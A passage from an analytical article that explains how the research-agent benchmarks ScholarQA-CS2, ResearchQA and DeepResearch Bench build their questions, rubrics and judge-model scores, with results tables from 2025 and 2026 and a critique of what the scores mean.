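| ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4 | Shared papers | 78.3 ± 2.2 | $0.39 |
| STORM | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 | Own | 78.3 ± 2.4 | $0.09 |
| FutureHouse Falcon | GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini | Own | 77.6 ± 1.3 | $0.40 |
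| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Sonar | Own | 67.3 ± 1.2 | $0.42 |
| OpenScholar-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Shared papers | 58.0 ± 2.6 | $0.004 |
| You.com research service | Unknown | Own | 55.0 ± 2.2 | Not reported |
| ReAct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shared papers | 52.8 ± 8.0 | $0.06 |

Ai2's own system, Scholar QA, came first, but the result calls for some caution because the questions came from users of an Ai2 demo and the papers from an Ai2 index. Bragg and colleagues did work with Elicit, FutureHouse and SciSpace to test their products fairly. Scholar QA's lead over Elicit is also small, as two versions of it scored 85.9 and 86.2, statistically level with Elicit's 85.5. Bragg and colleagues attribute the high scores of Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace to their citations, so the table is weak evidence that these three cover a subject better than the systems just below them.

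The most informative comparisons are between Scholar QA and ReAct, because both search the same papers. ReAct is a very simple agent in which a language model chooses a search, reads the results and repeats this until it submits an answer. Scholar QA follows a fixed procedure. It retrieves passages, ranks them, and then writes the report in several steps. With Claude Sonnet 4, both cost 39 cents per question and Scholar QA scored 7.9 points higher. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was almost 35 points, though Scholar QA cost twice as much. A well-designed procedure evidently matters a lot when the model is cheap. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge, but that cannot explain the gap, since it wrote the answers for both systems.

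A more expensive model did not necessarily raise a system's score. Scholar QA cost almost nine times as much with GPT-5 as with Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored slightly lower, but ReAct gained 13.4 points when GPT-5 replaced OpenAI's earlier o3. Bragg and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 for simple agents like ReAct, which could make it less adaptable to other procedures. Scholar QA with Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than three times as much when it added tables comparing the cited papers, and the resulting gain of 1.7 points could be due to chance.

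ReAct with GPT-5 matched OpenAI Deep Research's average score at about a fifth of the cost. But its interval is two and a half times as wide, which means its scores varied that much more from question to question. A user who needs one dependable report might reasonably prefer OpenAI Deep Research.

The citation rules partly explain Perplexity's low score. Its software did not supply quotes from the sources it cited, so the team scored it as though it gave only titles and web addresses. It could therefore get at most half credit on both citation scores, and it scored 67.3 overall out of a possible 75.

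OpenScholar-8B had done well on the older benchmark, but in 2025 it was near the bottom on ScholarQA-CS2, about 30 points behind Ai2's newer system. It did, however, cost less than half a cent per question. Its score of 58.0 can't be compared with the 51.1 it got on ScholarQA-CS, because the questions, rubrics and scoring formula had all changed.

A report can satisfy a ScholarQA-CS2 rubric with a modest selection of papers, as long as they support the expected points, so scores in the eighties don't mean that a system finds nearly everything relevant to a question. Systems scored much lower on PaperFindingBench, another test in AstaBench, where they must return a ranked list of the papers that fit a description. Bragg and colleagues deliberately filled it with hard searches. The best system scored 39.7, and ReAct with GPT-5 scored 26.4.

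## What does ResearchQA measure?

ResearchQA measures how much of the important content on a research question a system can cover in about 250 words. Its questions come from survey articles, in which specialists review the published work on a topic. These articles already contain expert judgement about what matters in a field, so Yifei and colleagues had a language model turn them into questions and rubrics instead of hiring specialists to write questions. This was cheap enough to do in 75 fields.

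### From survey articles to questions

The team started with the 20 journals and conferences in each field that have the highest h5-index on Google Scholar. A venue has an h5-index of 50 if 50 of its papers from the past five years have at least 50 citations each. The team then searched three databases for articles from these venues with a phrase such as "a review" or "meta-analysis" in the title. Since "survey" can also mean a questionnaire, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to filter out articles that were not literature reviews, based on their titles.

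| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Articles with a suitable title | 615,000 |
| Articles the team could download in full | 134,000 |
| Articles that GPT-4.1 mini classed as literature reviews | 54,000 |
| Sections in those articles | 886,000 |
| Sections suitable for writing a question | 319,000 |
| Questions left after all filters | 21,400 |

A suitable section had at least three sentences and three citations. ResearchQA excluded introductions, conclusions, and any section with "limitation" or "future" in its title. Surveys often discuss weaknesses and open problems in those sections, so ResearchQA probably has fewer questions about these topics than researchers would ask.

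For each remaining section, GPT-4.1 mini arranged the content as a tree of small questions, each linked to the sentences that answer it. It then wrote one broader question of under 20 words and a reference answer that used only material from the section. The question had to draw on at least three of the section's sentences. In an example from the instructions, a section on databases of the world's languages leads to the question "What are the differences between publicly available linguistic typology databases?", which draws on 14 sentences.

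About one question in 15 passed the filters. For the two most important filters, GPT-4.1 mini scored each question from 1 to 10.

One score rated whether a question stands alone, meaning that a reader can understand it without the survey, and a question needed at least 7 to pass. The instructions define this as whether a junior researcher could have asked the question, and they assign low scores to advanced topics as well as to unexplained jargon. The filter therefore removes some of the hardest questions along with the unclear ones. It is not very strict, though, because a question about heat treatment of "FeCoNiCrMn and AlSiTiCrFeCoNi coatings" passed.

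The other score rated how much experts' answers would differ, and a question had to score 4 or lower to be kept. In the instructions, a question about the differences between two kinds of parser (software that analyses sentence structure) scores 1, because most experts would give similar answers. A question about popular uses of knowledge graphs scores 10. This filter makes the scoring fairer, since a short rubric can't cover many different good answers, but it also removes a common kind of research question. Requests for lists of datasets or benchmarks score high under the instructions, so the ScholarQA-CS question about datasets for type inference would probably have been removed.

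After further checks, 75 fields had at least 50 questions each. The test set has 50 questions from each of these fields, or 3,750 (rounded to 3,700 in the paper). Another 703 questions are for validation, and developers can use the remaining 16,900 to train and tune their systems.

Taking 50 questions per field stops the largest fields from dominating, but the broad subject areas are still very unequal in size. Health and medicine have about 1,800 test questions, almost half of the total, while economics has 50 because it counts as a single field.

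Each question also comes with the date of its survey, and systems are told to answer as of that date. Even so, about 30% of the sources they cited were published after that date, though this made little difference to their scores.

### Rubrics from surveys and from a model's memory

GPT-4.1 mini also wrote the rubrics, using two methods. For a survey rubric, it received the question and the reference answer, and every item had to come from that answer. For what the paper calls a parametric rubric, it received only the question and relied on its training.

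Both methods produce a mix of items. Half require specific information, such as a finding or a comparison. A quarter require an explanation in some depth, and the rest require a citation to a specific paper.

The benchmark combines the two rubrics. GPT-4.1 mini removes duplicates, ranks the remaining items by importance and keeps up to eight. The team also discards any item that names a paper it can't match on Google Scholar, because the model sometimes invents papers when it works from memory. The final rubrics average about 7.5 items each, or 160,000 in all, and about 61% of the items come from the surveys.

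So nearly two fifths of the rubric items come from GPT-4.1 mini rather than from surveys. These items can fill gaps, since a survey section may not cover everything a question calls for, but they may also reward general points that language models tend to make anyway. The items from surveys also depend on what a language model selected from one section of one article, and another survey of the same topic might stress different things.

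Yifei and colleagues illustrate the rubrics with a question about arithmetic in language models: if a model has seen certain terms more often in its training data, does it reason better with numbers when its prompt contains only a few examples? The question comes from a 2024 survey of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The paper shows three items from its rubric:

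- refer to the "performance gap" in a 2022 paper by Razeghi and colleagues
- include examples of studies or experiments that investigate the effect
- discuss the correlation between the frequency of terms and numerical reasoning

The sample answer gets 0 out of 4 for the performance gap, 4 for the examples and 1 ("barely") for the correlation. Its total on these three items is 5 out of 12, or 42%.

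The item on the performance gap tests specialist knowledge well, because an answer can satisfy it only by including a particular finding from a particular paper. The item on correlation adds very little to the question. The team's rule for detecting empty items misses it, because an item passes if it contains one substantive word that is not in the question, and "correlation" is such a word.

Another published rubric, for a question about how to shorten the training of the early language model BERT, also mixes specific and general items. One item requires a detailed explanation of LAMB, an optimisation method, and another requires a citation to the paper that introduced it. A third requires only strategies that increase computational efficiency, which almost any relevant answer would include. A sample answer from GPT-4o, which had web search, didn't mention LAMB. It lost most of the marks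 on the first two items but got full marks on the third.

### What the experts thought of the questions and rubrics

Thirty-one experts, nearly all of them PhD students, rated samples of the questions and rubric items. Fifteen work in natural language processing and six in computer vision. Genetics, economics and psychology had one expert each, and 67 of the 75 fields had none. The ratings are therefore much better evidence about AI questions than about history or surgery questions.

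The experts rated 96% of the questions at least slightly likely to reflect what a researcher would want to know, and about 80% at least slightly likely to be worded as a researcher would word them. "Slightly likely" is a weak endorsement, however, and the experts rarely chose "very likely" on either measure.

The experts also rated questions that the model had written from survey titles alone. These were about as relevant and natural as the full pipeline's questions, but more of them were too open-ended. The experts considered 87% of them closed or only partly open, compared with 93% of the full pipeline's questions. Extracting and filtering sections seems to have made the questions easier to score, but not much more useful to researchers.

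The experts thought that 87% of the hybrid rubric items deserved at least a sentence in an answer. But they expected that leaving an item out would make the answer worse for only 69 to 74% of items, depending on the type of rubric.

That matters because ResearchQA weights every item equally, whereas ScholarQA-CS and ScholarQA-CS2 count essential items double. An answer could lose a quarter of its marks for leaving out points that an expert would not consider essential.

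The experts complained most about the rubrics written purely from memory. They marked 11% of those items as empty, wrong or unclear, often because an item named a paper that does not exist.

### How coverage works

GPT-4.1 mini is also the judge model. It scores each rubric item from 0 ("not at all" covered) to 4 ("completely"). An answer's coverage is its total score divided by the maximum possible, and a system's coverage is the average over its answers.

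One published example is a question about how two kinds of blood pressure drug, beta-blockers and diuretics, affect patients who also have sleep apnoea. Perplexity's deep research agent got these scores on the eight items:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of diuretics on blood pressure | 4 |
| Effect of diuretics on sleep apnoea | 4 |
| How each drug works | 3 |
| Role of fluid retention | 3 |
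| Effect of beta-blockers on sleep apnoea | 3 |
| Effect of beta-blockers on both blood pressure readings | 1 |
| Effect of taking both drugs together | 0 |
| Citation to a trial from 2000 | 0 |

The total is 18 out of 32, so coverage is 56%. A doctor might well mind the missing discussion of combined treatment more than the missing citation, but the answer lost four points for each.

As in ScholarQA-CS2, coverage does not measure whether an answer is correct. For example, one rubric item for the question about metal coatings requires an answer to state that heat treatment improves the wear resistance of both coatings. Claude Sonnet 4, working with retrieved papers, wrote that the treatment made little difference to one of them, and cited a study. The judge still gave it 3 out of 4.

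The rubric may be wrong rather than the answer, but a score of 3 makes no sense either way. The published answer also repeats a paragraph, and its coverage was 87.5%.

### The tournament and its combined judge

ResearchQA also ranks systems by comparing their answers in pairs. Yifei and colleagues combined the judge model's choice of the better answer with the rubric scores, and the combination agreed more closely with experts' preferences than the judge model's choice alone.

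The judge chooses between the two answers twice, with their order reversed the second time, because judge models can favour whichever answer they see first. An answer earns four points each time the judge chooses it:

total = 4 × (number of times chosen) + sum of rubric item scores

The answer with the higher total wins. Suppose answer A gets 22 of 32 rubric points and answer B gets 18. If the judge chooses B both times, B gains eight points and wins by 26 to 22, although it covers less of the rubric. If the judge chooses whichever answer comes first, each gains four points and A wins by 26 to 22.

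Being chosen twice is worth as much as fully covering two more items, or 25 percentage points of coverage on an eight-item rubric. Most of the systems differ by much less than this on average, so the judge's direct choice probably decides many of the comparisons.

The team ran about 7,700 comparisons and converted the results into ratings like those used in chess. If one system's rating is d points above another's, its expected share of wins is:

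1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Perplexity's deep research agent had a rating of 1505, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 1244. The 261-point difference gives Perplexity an expected win rate of 82% against Gemini.

### Results from 2025

Yifei and colleagues tested 18 systems: plain models, models with simple retrieval, and what the paper calls "agentic" systems, which have more elaborate features such as built-in web search or a step that revises the answer.

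| System | Kind | Coverage (%) | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Agentic | 75.3 | 1505 |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | Agentic | 72.7 | 1145 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | Agentic | 69.2 | 1149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain | 68.8 | 1244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google Search | Agentic | 68.5 | 960 |
| Qwen3-32B | Plain | 66.6 | 1038 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | Agentic | 66.0 | 992 |
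| GPT-4.1 | Plain | 65.4 | 1080 |
| GPT-4.1 | Retrieval | 64.8 | 1020 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | Agentic | 64.3 | 1115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 64.3 | 1099 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retrieval | 62.5 | 972 |
| Qwen3-32B | Retrieval | 60.9 | 1011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrieval | 59.9 | 945 |
| OpenScholar-8B with feedback | Agentic | 58.7 | 769 |
| Perplexity Sonar | Agentic | 58.6 | 862 |
| OpenScholar-8B | Retrieval | 54.7 | 478 |
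| Llama 3.3 70B | Plain | 53.4 | 617 |

Only the two deep research agents had coverage above 70%. OpenAI's agent cost about $1.15 per question, so the team scored it on only a fifth of the test set. The estimate is still fairly precise, with a standard error of about half a point.

The same system comes first in both rankings, but the order below it differs a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same coverage with and without Google Search, yet its rating was 284 points lower with search. The version with search came fifth for coverage and thirteenth in the tournament, so the judge must usually have preferred the plain model's answers when it compared them directly.

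#### Differences between fields

Averaged over all 18 systems, coverage was 3.2 points higher in the physical sciences than in health and medicine, and 4.8 points higher than in the humanities. The humanities were among the two lowest-scoring areas for every system. Economics was the highest-scoring area for 13 of the 18, but it had only 50 questions, so this could easily be chance.

It is hard to tell whether the systems know less about the humanities or whether the humanities rubrics are worse. Hardly any of the experts could have judged those rubrics. The team found only 362 humanities questions, compared with 7,500 in health and medicine.

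The results suggest that access to sources matters for health questions, which a benchmark limited to computer science could not have shown. Web search raised Claude Sonnet 4's coverage by 6.6 points on health questions but by only 0.9 points in engineering and computer science. Both deep research agents did slightly better on health than on engineering and computer science, while all five plain models did worse on health.

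#### Which rubric items are hardest

ResearchQA sorted its rubric items by keyword and counted how often the best system, Perplexity's deep research agent, failed to fully cover an item. The agent fell short far more often on citation items than on any other type.

| Type of item | Share of all items (%) | Not completely covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 8.3 | 89.3 |
| Limitation | 2.7 | 52.4 |
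| Comparison | 14.2 | 51.9 |
| Example | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| Cause or impact | 15.5 | 46.3 |
| Other | 48.1 | 43.6 |

For instance, one limitation item requires an answer to explain why a type of bowel scan can miss small or flat growths, and one comparison item requires reaction rates before and after a catalyst becomes saturated.

The paper counts any score below 4 out of 4 as an error, which makes the failures look worse than they are. Across all item types, the agent scored below 4 on about half of the items, but its coverage was 75%, so it must have averaged roughly half marks on those items. Apart from citations, the differences between types are also fairly small.

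Items about the limitations of studies make up under 3% of the total, so they have little influence on the overall score. A system that never mentioned a study's weaknesses would lose less than three points of coverage, although many researchers would consider its answers seriously incomplete.

#### Later use of the benchmark

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use ResearchQA to test methods for training deep research agents. *DEEPRUBRIC* keeps GPT-4.1 mini as the judge but uses only 200 questions, fewer than three per field. If scores vary from question to question as much as they did in 2025, a system's coverage on 200 questions has a margin of error of about two points either way. A sample that small can show a large improvement, but it provides almost no information about individual fields.

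### Why retrieval lowered coverage

Yifei and colleagues tested four models both from memory and with retrieval, and all four had lower coverage with retrieval. Coverage fell by 8.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.7 for Qwen3-32B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.6 for GPT-4.1. The researchers did not test why, but the test's design suggests several possible reasons.

For each question, the retrieval systems collected up to 50 papers from Google Scholar and gave the model the 20 passages most similar to the question. These passages may repeat one another and leave out much of the topic. A model that sticks closely to them could write a narrower answer than it would from memory, especially in 250 words.

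The team also removed the survey behind each question from the retrieval systems' search results, so that a system could not copy the source of the rubric. This was a sensible precaution, but it took away what was probably the most useful document. A model without retrieval might have been trained on the same survey.

The rubric items that GPT-4.1 mini generated from memory may also favour models without retrieval, since another language model can probably produce the same points without looking anything up.

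Finally, coverage gives little credit for the main advantage of retrieval: readers can check the sources. A citation raises an answer's score only if the rubric names that paper, and the judge does not check whether the other references exist. ScholarQA-CS, by contrast, rewards citations and excerpts, and simple retrieval raised GPT-4o's score on that benchmark. Gemini's lower coverage therefore doesn't show that its answers were less useful to a researcher.

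None of this explains why Gemini lost so much more than GPT-4.1. Each system selected passages with a different tool, made by its model's developer. Gemini may have received worse passages or used them less well. Giving both models the same passages would separate the two explanations.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 4.9 points when it could run up to three web searches, so the results do not show that searching is harmful in general. However, its answers also became about 100 words longer. Unlike the retrieval systems, it could choose what to search for and search again if the first results were poor.

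## What does DeepResearch Bench measure?

DeepResearch Bench measures how well an agent's report on a general web research task compares with a stored report on the same task, as scored by a judge model. Its 100 tasks extend to investment, travel, fashion and law, and an agent may use anything it finds online, whereas the questions in the other benchmarks are about the scholarly literature. The main score, RACE, covers the quality of the report, and a separate procedure, FACT, checks the citations. Du and colleagues presented the benchmark at ICLR in 2026.

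Another benchmark with almost the same name, FutureSearch's *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse and colleagues, 2025), scores web research agents quite differently. According to Epoch AI, a research group, it gives agents saved web pages instead of the live web and scores each task from 0 to 1.

### Topics from users, tasks from experts

Du and colleagues started with 96,147 anonymised queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, selected the 44,019 (46%) that it judged to need several rounds of searching, some analysis and a full report. That is a surprisingly large share of queries to an ordinary chatbot, so the model may have applied these criteria loosely.

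The same model sorted these queries into 22 topics. The team then divided 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, among the topics in roughly the same proportions as the queries.

The team used the queries only to set how many tasks each topic received. People with a PhD or more than five years' experience in a field proposed the tasks, and the team screened them for clarity and difficulty. The mix of topics therefore reflects what one chatbot's users wanted to know, but the tasks are deliberately hard. ScholarQA-CS2 instead used people's own questions and kept their awkward wording.

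The two largest topics in DeepResearch Bench are science and technology, and finance and business, according to Du and colleagues' project page. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (Prateek, 2026) lists all 22 topics, which include health, hardware and software development, as well as religion, games, food and dining, and home and hobbies. The topics average fewer than five tasks each.

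A task in the science category need not be a question about papers. The project page describes tasks that include technical analysis of new technologies, market research and reviews of the scientific literature. The overall score is therefore indirect evidence of how well a tool would handle a scientist's literature reviews.

Prateek's results suggest that the overall score may still be a fair guide to performance on the science tasks. His own agent scored 46.4 on science and technology and 46.2 overall. Its topic scores ranged from 42.4 for travel to 50.8 for software, but some of these must depend on only a few tasks. Du and colleagues also found that most systems scored fairly consistently across topics. The main exception was the transport tasks in Chinese, on which every system scored below its own average.

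*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests models that grade research reports, illustrates RACE with a typical subject, the question of how the world's wealthiest governments invest. A good report would probably rely on the accounts of state investment funds, government documents and the financial press. Academic papers could help, but an agent that searched only those would miss much of the evidence.

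### How RACE scores a report

RACE stands for "Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation". It scores four dimensions of a report:

- comprehensiveness: whether the report covers the important areas
- insight: how deeply it analyses causes, effects and trends
- instruction following: whether it stays on the subject and answers the question
- readability: whether it has a clear structure and fluent language

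The published definition of comprehensiveness refers to "key areas of the industry", which fits market research better than a review of papers.

Before RACE scores a report, a language model removes the citations and reference list. Du and colleagues do this because long or complicated citations can distort the judge's scores. A report's RACE score therefore doesn't depend on whether its sources are good, or even real. Only FACT examines sources.

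#### Weights and criteria for each task

The judge model first reads the task and decides how much weight to give each dimension. It does this several times, and RACE uses the average. In an example from the instructions, the task is to analyse whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars. Insight gets a weight of 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

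The judge then writes a list of criteria for each dimension and gives each criterion its own weight. For a task about how remote work affects commercial property in large US cities, the example criteria for comprehensiveness include:

| Criterion | Weight within comprehensiveness |
|---|---|
| Effects on offices, shops and industrial buildings | 0.20 |
| Trends in remote work | 0.15 |
| Differences between cities | 0.15 |
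| Wider economic and social consequences | 0.10 |

These criteria are similar to a rubric, but the judge writes them from the task alone, without reading any sources. They also describe what a report should discuss, but not what it should conclude. For instance, the criterion on offices requires data on vacancy rates but does not contain the correct rates. The judge has no instruction to check facts when scoring, so a thorough and well-organised report could score highly with the wrong figures.

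This approach has an advantage over ScholarQA-CS2 because a broad criterion such as "wider consequences" leaves room for a point that nobody anticipated. In ScholarQA-CS2, a good point earns no coverage if none of the ten pooled answers made it. DeepResearch Bench also stores the criteria with the tasks, so every system is graded against the same list.

#### Scoring two reports together

The judge reads the new report and the reference report together, compares them on each criterion and scores both from 0 to 10, with fractions allowed. A score of 4 to 6 means average, and 8 or more means excellent. Du and colleagues chose the reference reports from the output of Google's Gemini Deep Research in April 2025.

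The weights turn the criterion scores into one score per dimension, and then into a total for each report. The final score, multiplied by 100, is:

target / (target + reference)

Here "target" is the new report's total. Suppose the task about charging stations produces these scores:

| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 8 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
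| Instruction following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 9 | 8 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.15 | 8.00 |

The new report's final score is 7.15 / (7.15 + 8.00), or 47.2. If the judge had swapped the weights for insight and readability, the report's total would have been 7.75 and its final score 49.2. Swapping the weights is an extreme change for one task, but it shows that they can matter when systems have similar scores.

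### What a RACE score means

Two reports of equal quality each get half of the combined points, so a score of 50 means that the new report is as good as the reference. Even if both reports earned only 2 out of 10 each, the new one would score 50.

A score of 45 means that the new report earned about 82% as many points as the reference (45 for every 55). Du and colleagues compare scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100, but the formula makes the gap about 18%, almost twice the 10% their comparison implies. Near 50, each extra point represents about 4% of the reference's total, compared with about 2% near 30. Small gaps between the leading systems therefore reflect larger differences in the judge's marks than the scores suggest.

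The formula also makes the maximum score depend on the reference. If the reference earns 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores 10 / (10 + 8), or 55.6.

| Reference's total (out of 10) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 6 | 62.5 |
| 7 | 58.8 |
| 8 | 55.6 |
| 9 | 52.6 |

However, the reference's total is not fixed. The judge rescores the reference with each new report, and may give it a lower total if the new report is much better. The highest possible score can therefore vary between systems, even on the same task.

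A generous judge also pushes scores towards 50. If the judge gives the new report 6 and the reference 8, the final score is 42.9. If a stricter judge took two points off both reports, the gap between them would be the same, but the final score would be 40.0. Changing the judge could therefore move every system's score even if the reports stayed the same.

RACE calculates the ratio for each task and then averages the ratios, as the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) notes in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, which describes a research agent from the Chinese company Meituan. This method slightly favours consistent systems. If the reference earns 6 points on each of two tasks, a system that also earns 6 on both scores 50. A system that earns 9 and then 3 has the same total points, but it scores 60.0 and 33.3, an average of 46.7. For the same reason, converting an average score into a percentage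 of the reference's points gives only an approximation.

Two very different reports can also get the same score. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark that reuses six of these tasks, gives the example of two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One estimates the market's size and how uncertain that estimate is, while the other divides the consumers into groups with different needs. An investor and a shop owner might well prefer different reports. The four dimension scores would do little to help them choose, since both reports could be equally insightful.

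### Results from 2025

Du and colleagues tested four deep research agents and twelve ordinary language models with web search. They collected the reports between 1 April and 13 May 2025. The table shows the four agents and some of the other models. The last column converts the overall score into an approximate share of the reference's points.

| System | Overall | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability | Share of reference's points |
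|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 96% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 47.1 | 89% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 40.7 | 39.4 | 46.4 | 44.3 | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 39.0 | 37.7 | 45.8 | 41.5 | 69% |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 33.5 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 50% |
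| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 40% |

Gemini Deep Research also produced the reference reports, in the same month as the reports being scored, so the test largely compared it with itself and a score close to 50 was to be expected. The score is a useful check on the method, since a 40 or 60 would have suggested that the choice of references or the order of the two reports was distorting the results. But we can learn little from it about whether Gemini's reports were good.

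The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also a Gemini model, so it may have given higher scores to reports written in a style like its own. Later scores from a different company's judge suggest that this is unlikely to explain Gemini's lead over OpenAI.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well for a model that was not sold as a deep research agent, scoring slightly higher than Grok Deeper Search. Du and colleagues suggest this may be because it could search several times before answering. Repeated searching can't be enough by itself, though, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably had the same search settings and came last of the 16 systems.

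The systems differed most in insight. Among the four agents, insight scores spanned 13 points and instruction-following scores only 3. Even a fairly weak system could stay on the subject and respond to each part of a request, but matching the reference report's analysis was much harder, at least in the judge's opinion.

OpenAI Deep Research beat Gemini on instruction following, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the judge can distinguish between the dimensions. But the lead was only 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. The wide gaps in insight are better evidence, because a judge that scored each report on a general impression would have produced similar gaps in all four dimensions.

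### A new judge and the same references

The tasks and reference reports have not changed since 2025, but the model used as the judge has. For the original paper, Du and colleagues used a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In July 2025 they switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026 they announced that they would need another judge because Google planned to withdraw that model on 17 June.

On 11 May 2026 Du and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because it matched human preferences slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in their comparison. They also changed the step that removes citations so that it processes very long reports in pieces.

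The team kept the old and new scores on separate leaderboards during the changeover and promised to rescore the original paper's reports with GPT-5.5. This lets readers see how much the scores depend on the judge. The January figures below come from Prateek, and the September figures come from a copy of the official leaderboard in the LongCat team's report.

| Agent from 2025 | Original paper | Leaderboard, January 2026 | Leaderboard, September 2026 |
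|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 46.5 | 47.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 38.2 | 41.2 |

The four agents stayed in the same order, and Gemini still led OpenAI under a judge made by OpenAI. But scores moved by as much as 3 points between January and September. If the reports were the same, as the team's plan implies, the new judge and the new cleaning step must have caused the changes. A new system that beat Grok's January score by 3 points might be no better than Grok.

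Changes in the leaderboard's top score don't necessarily show whether agents have improved. The best score in Du and colleagues' April 2026 update was 57.0, for Xiaoyi DeepResearch, and the best in September was 56.0, but Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports for the first score and GPT-5.5 for the second. The entrants had also changed. Developers had to request a place on the new leaderboard and resubmit their reports, and Xiaoyi does not appear in the September copy.

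Research papers add to the confusion because they do not all use the official judge. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (May 2026) used GPT-5.5. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (June 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that had never been the official judge for RACE. The second paper repeated its evaluation three times and found little variation. This supports comparisons within the paper, but a consistent judge can still give different scores from another judge.

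#### Scores of newer systems

The fairest way to measure progress is to have the same judge score old and new reports. The LongCat team used GPT-5.5 to score its own agent and three current commercial products. The table shows these results beside the top two entries on the official leaderboard of 14 September 2026 and the two best agents from 2025.

| System | Overall | Insight | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
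| ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch (official entry) | 56.0 | 56.8 | 53.3 |
| cellcog-max (official entry) | 55.8 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.3 | 56.5 | 50.0 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 55.8 | 51.5 |
| Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.2 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research, 2025 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 49.6 |
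| OpenAI Deep Research, 2025 | 47.8 | 46.7 | 47.6 |

The score of OpenAI's product rose by about 7 points. Its reports earned roughly 92% as many points as the references in 2025 and about 122% by September 2026. Gemini's score hardly changed, but the LongCat team tested it with a model from Google's faster and cheaper Flash line, so the product may be able to score higher.

The exact order near the top is uncertain. LongCat leads ChatGPT by only 0.3 points, and the team says its results do not establish statistical significance. The LongCat agent completed all 100 tasks, but the number of scored tasks varied between products. The team also measured all four results itself, and they are not official leaderboard entries.

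Most of the recent progress has been in content. OpenAI's product gained 9 points for insight but only 4 for readability, and LongCat's reports are no more readable than the references from April 2025. The LongCat team acknowledges that its agent can write long, dense or repetitive reports, so a reader in a hurry might not agree with the judge that they are better.

Keeping the old references has made these comparisons possible, because a new set would have changed every score again. But the references are getting out of date. A report written in late 2026 can include a year and a half of events and research that an April 2025 reference could not, and may beat it partly for that reason. Newer systems could then look better on tasks about current markets or technology even if they were no better at research.

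The references are also becoming less useful as a standard. All 16 systems in the original paper scored below 50, the score for matching the reference. By September 2026, all ten newer entries on the official leaderboard scored above 50, and the top five were within 1.7 points of one another. A stronger reference would lower all their scores but might show more clearly which system is best.

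## How does each benchmark check citations?

The four benchmarks give credit for citations, but their judge models look at different evidence. The ScholarQABench judge reads a passage that the system received, the ScholarQA-CS2 judge reads a quote that the system supplies, and the DeepResearch Bench judge reads the web page behind a link. The ResearchQA judge reads no source and only checks whether the answer cites a particular paper.

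### ScholarQABench: supplied passages

In ScholarQABench, each citation is a number that points to a passage the system received before it wrote its answer. Citation recall counts only the claims that need a citation. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test, which joins all the passages cited for a sentence and checks whether the sentence follows from the combined text. Suppose an answer says that intra-list distance ignores the order of a list but α-nDCG takes it into account. If one cited passage covers the first metric and another covers the second, neither supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so the sentence gets full credit.

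To measure citation precision, Asai and colleagues check whether each citation supports the claim and whether removing it would weaken the remaining citations' support for the claim. For sentences like the one above, the removal test can give credit to a passage that supports only half of the sentence but is still needed.

The main citation score is F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

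F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A system with 90% precision and 30% recall has an F1 of 45%, while the plain average is 60%.

Models without retrieval have no passages to cite, so they list paper titles instead. The team checks whether each paper exists and, if it does, uses its abstract as the passage. A claim about the paper's results section could therefore fail the citation check even if the paper supports it.

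### ScholarQA-CS2: quotes from the source

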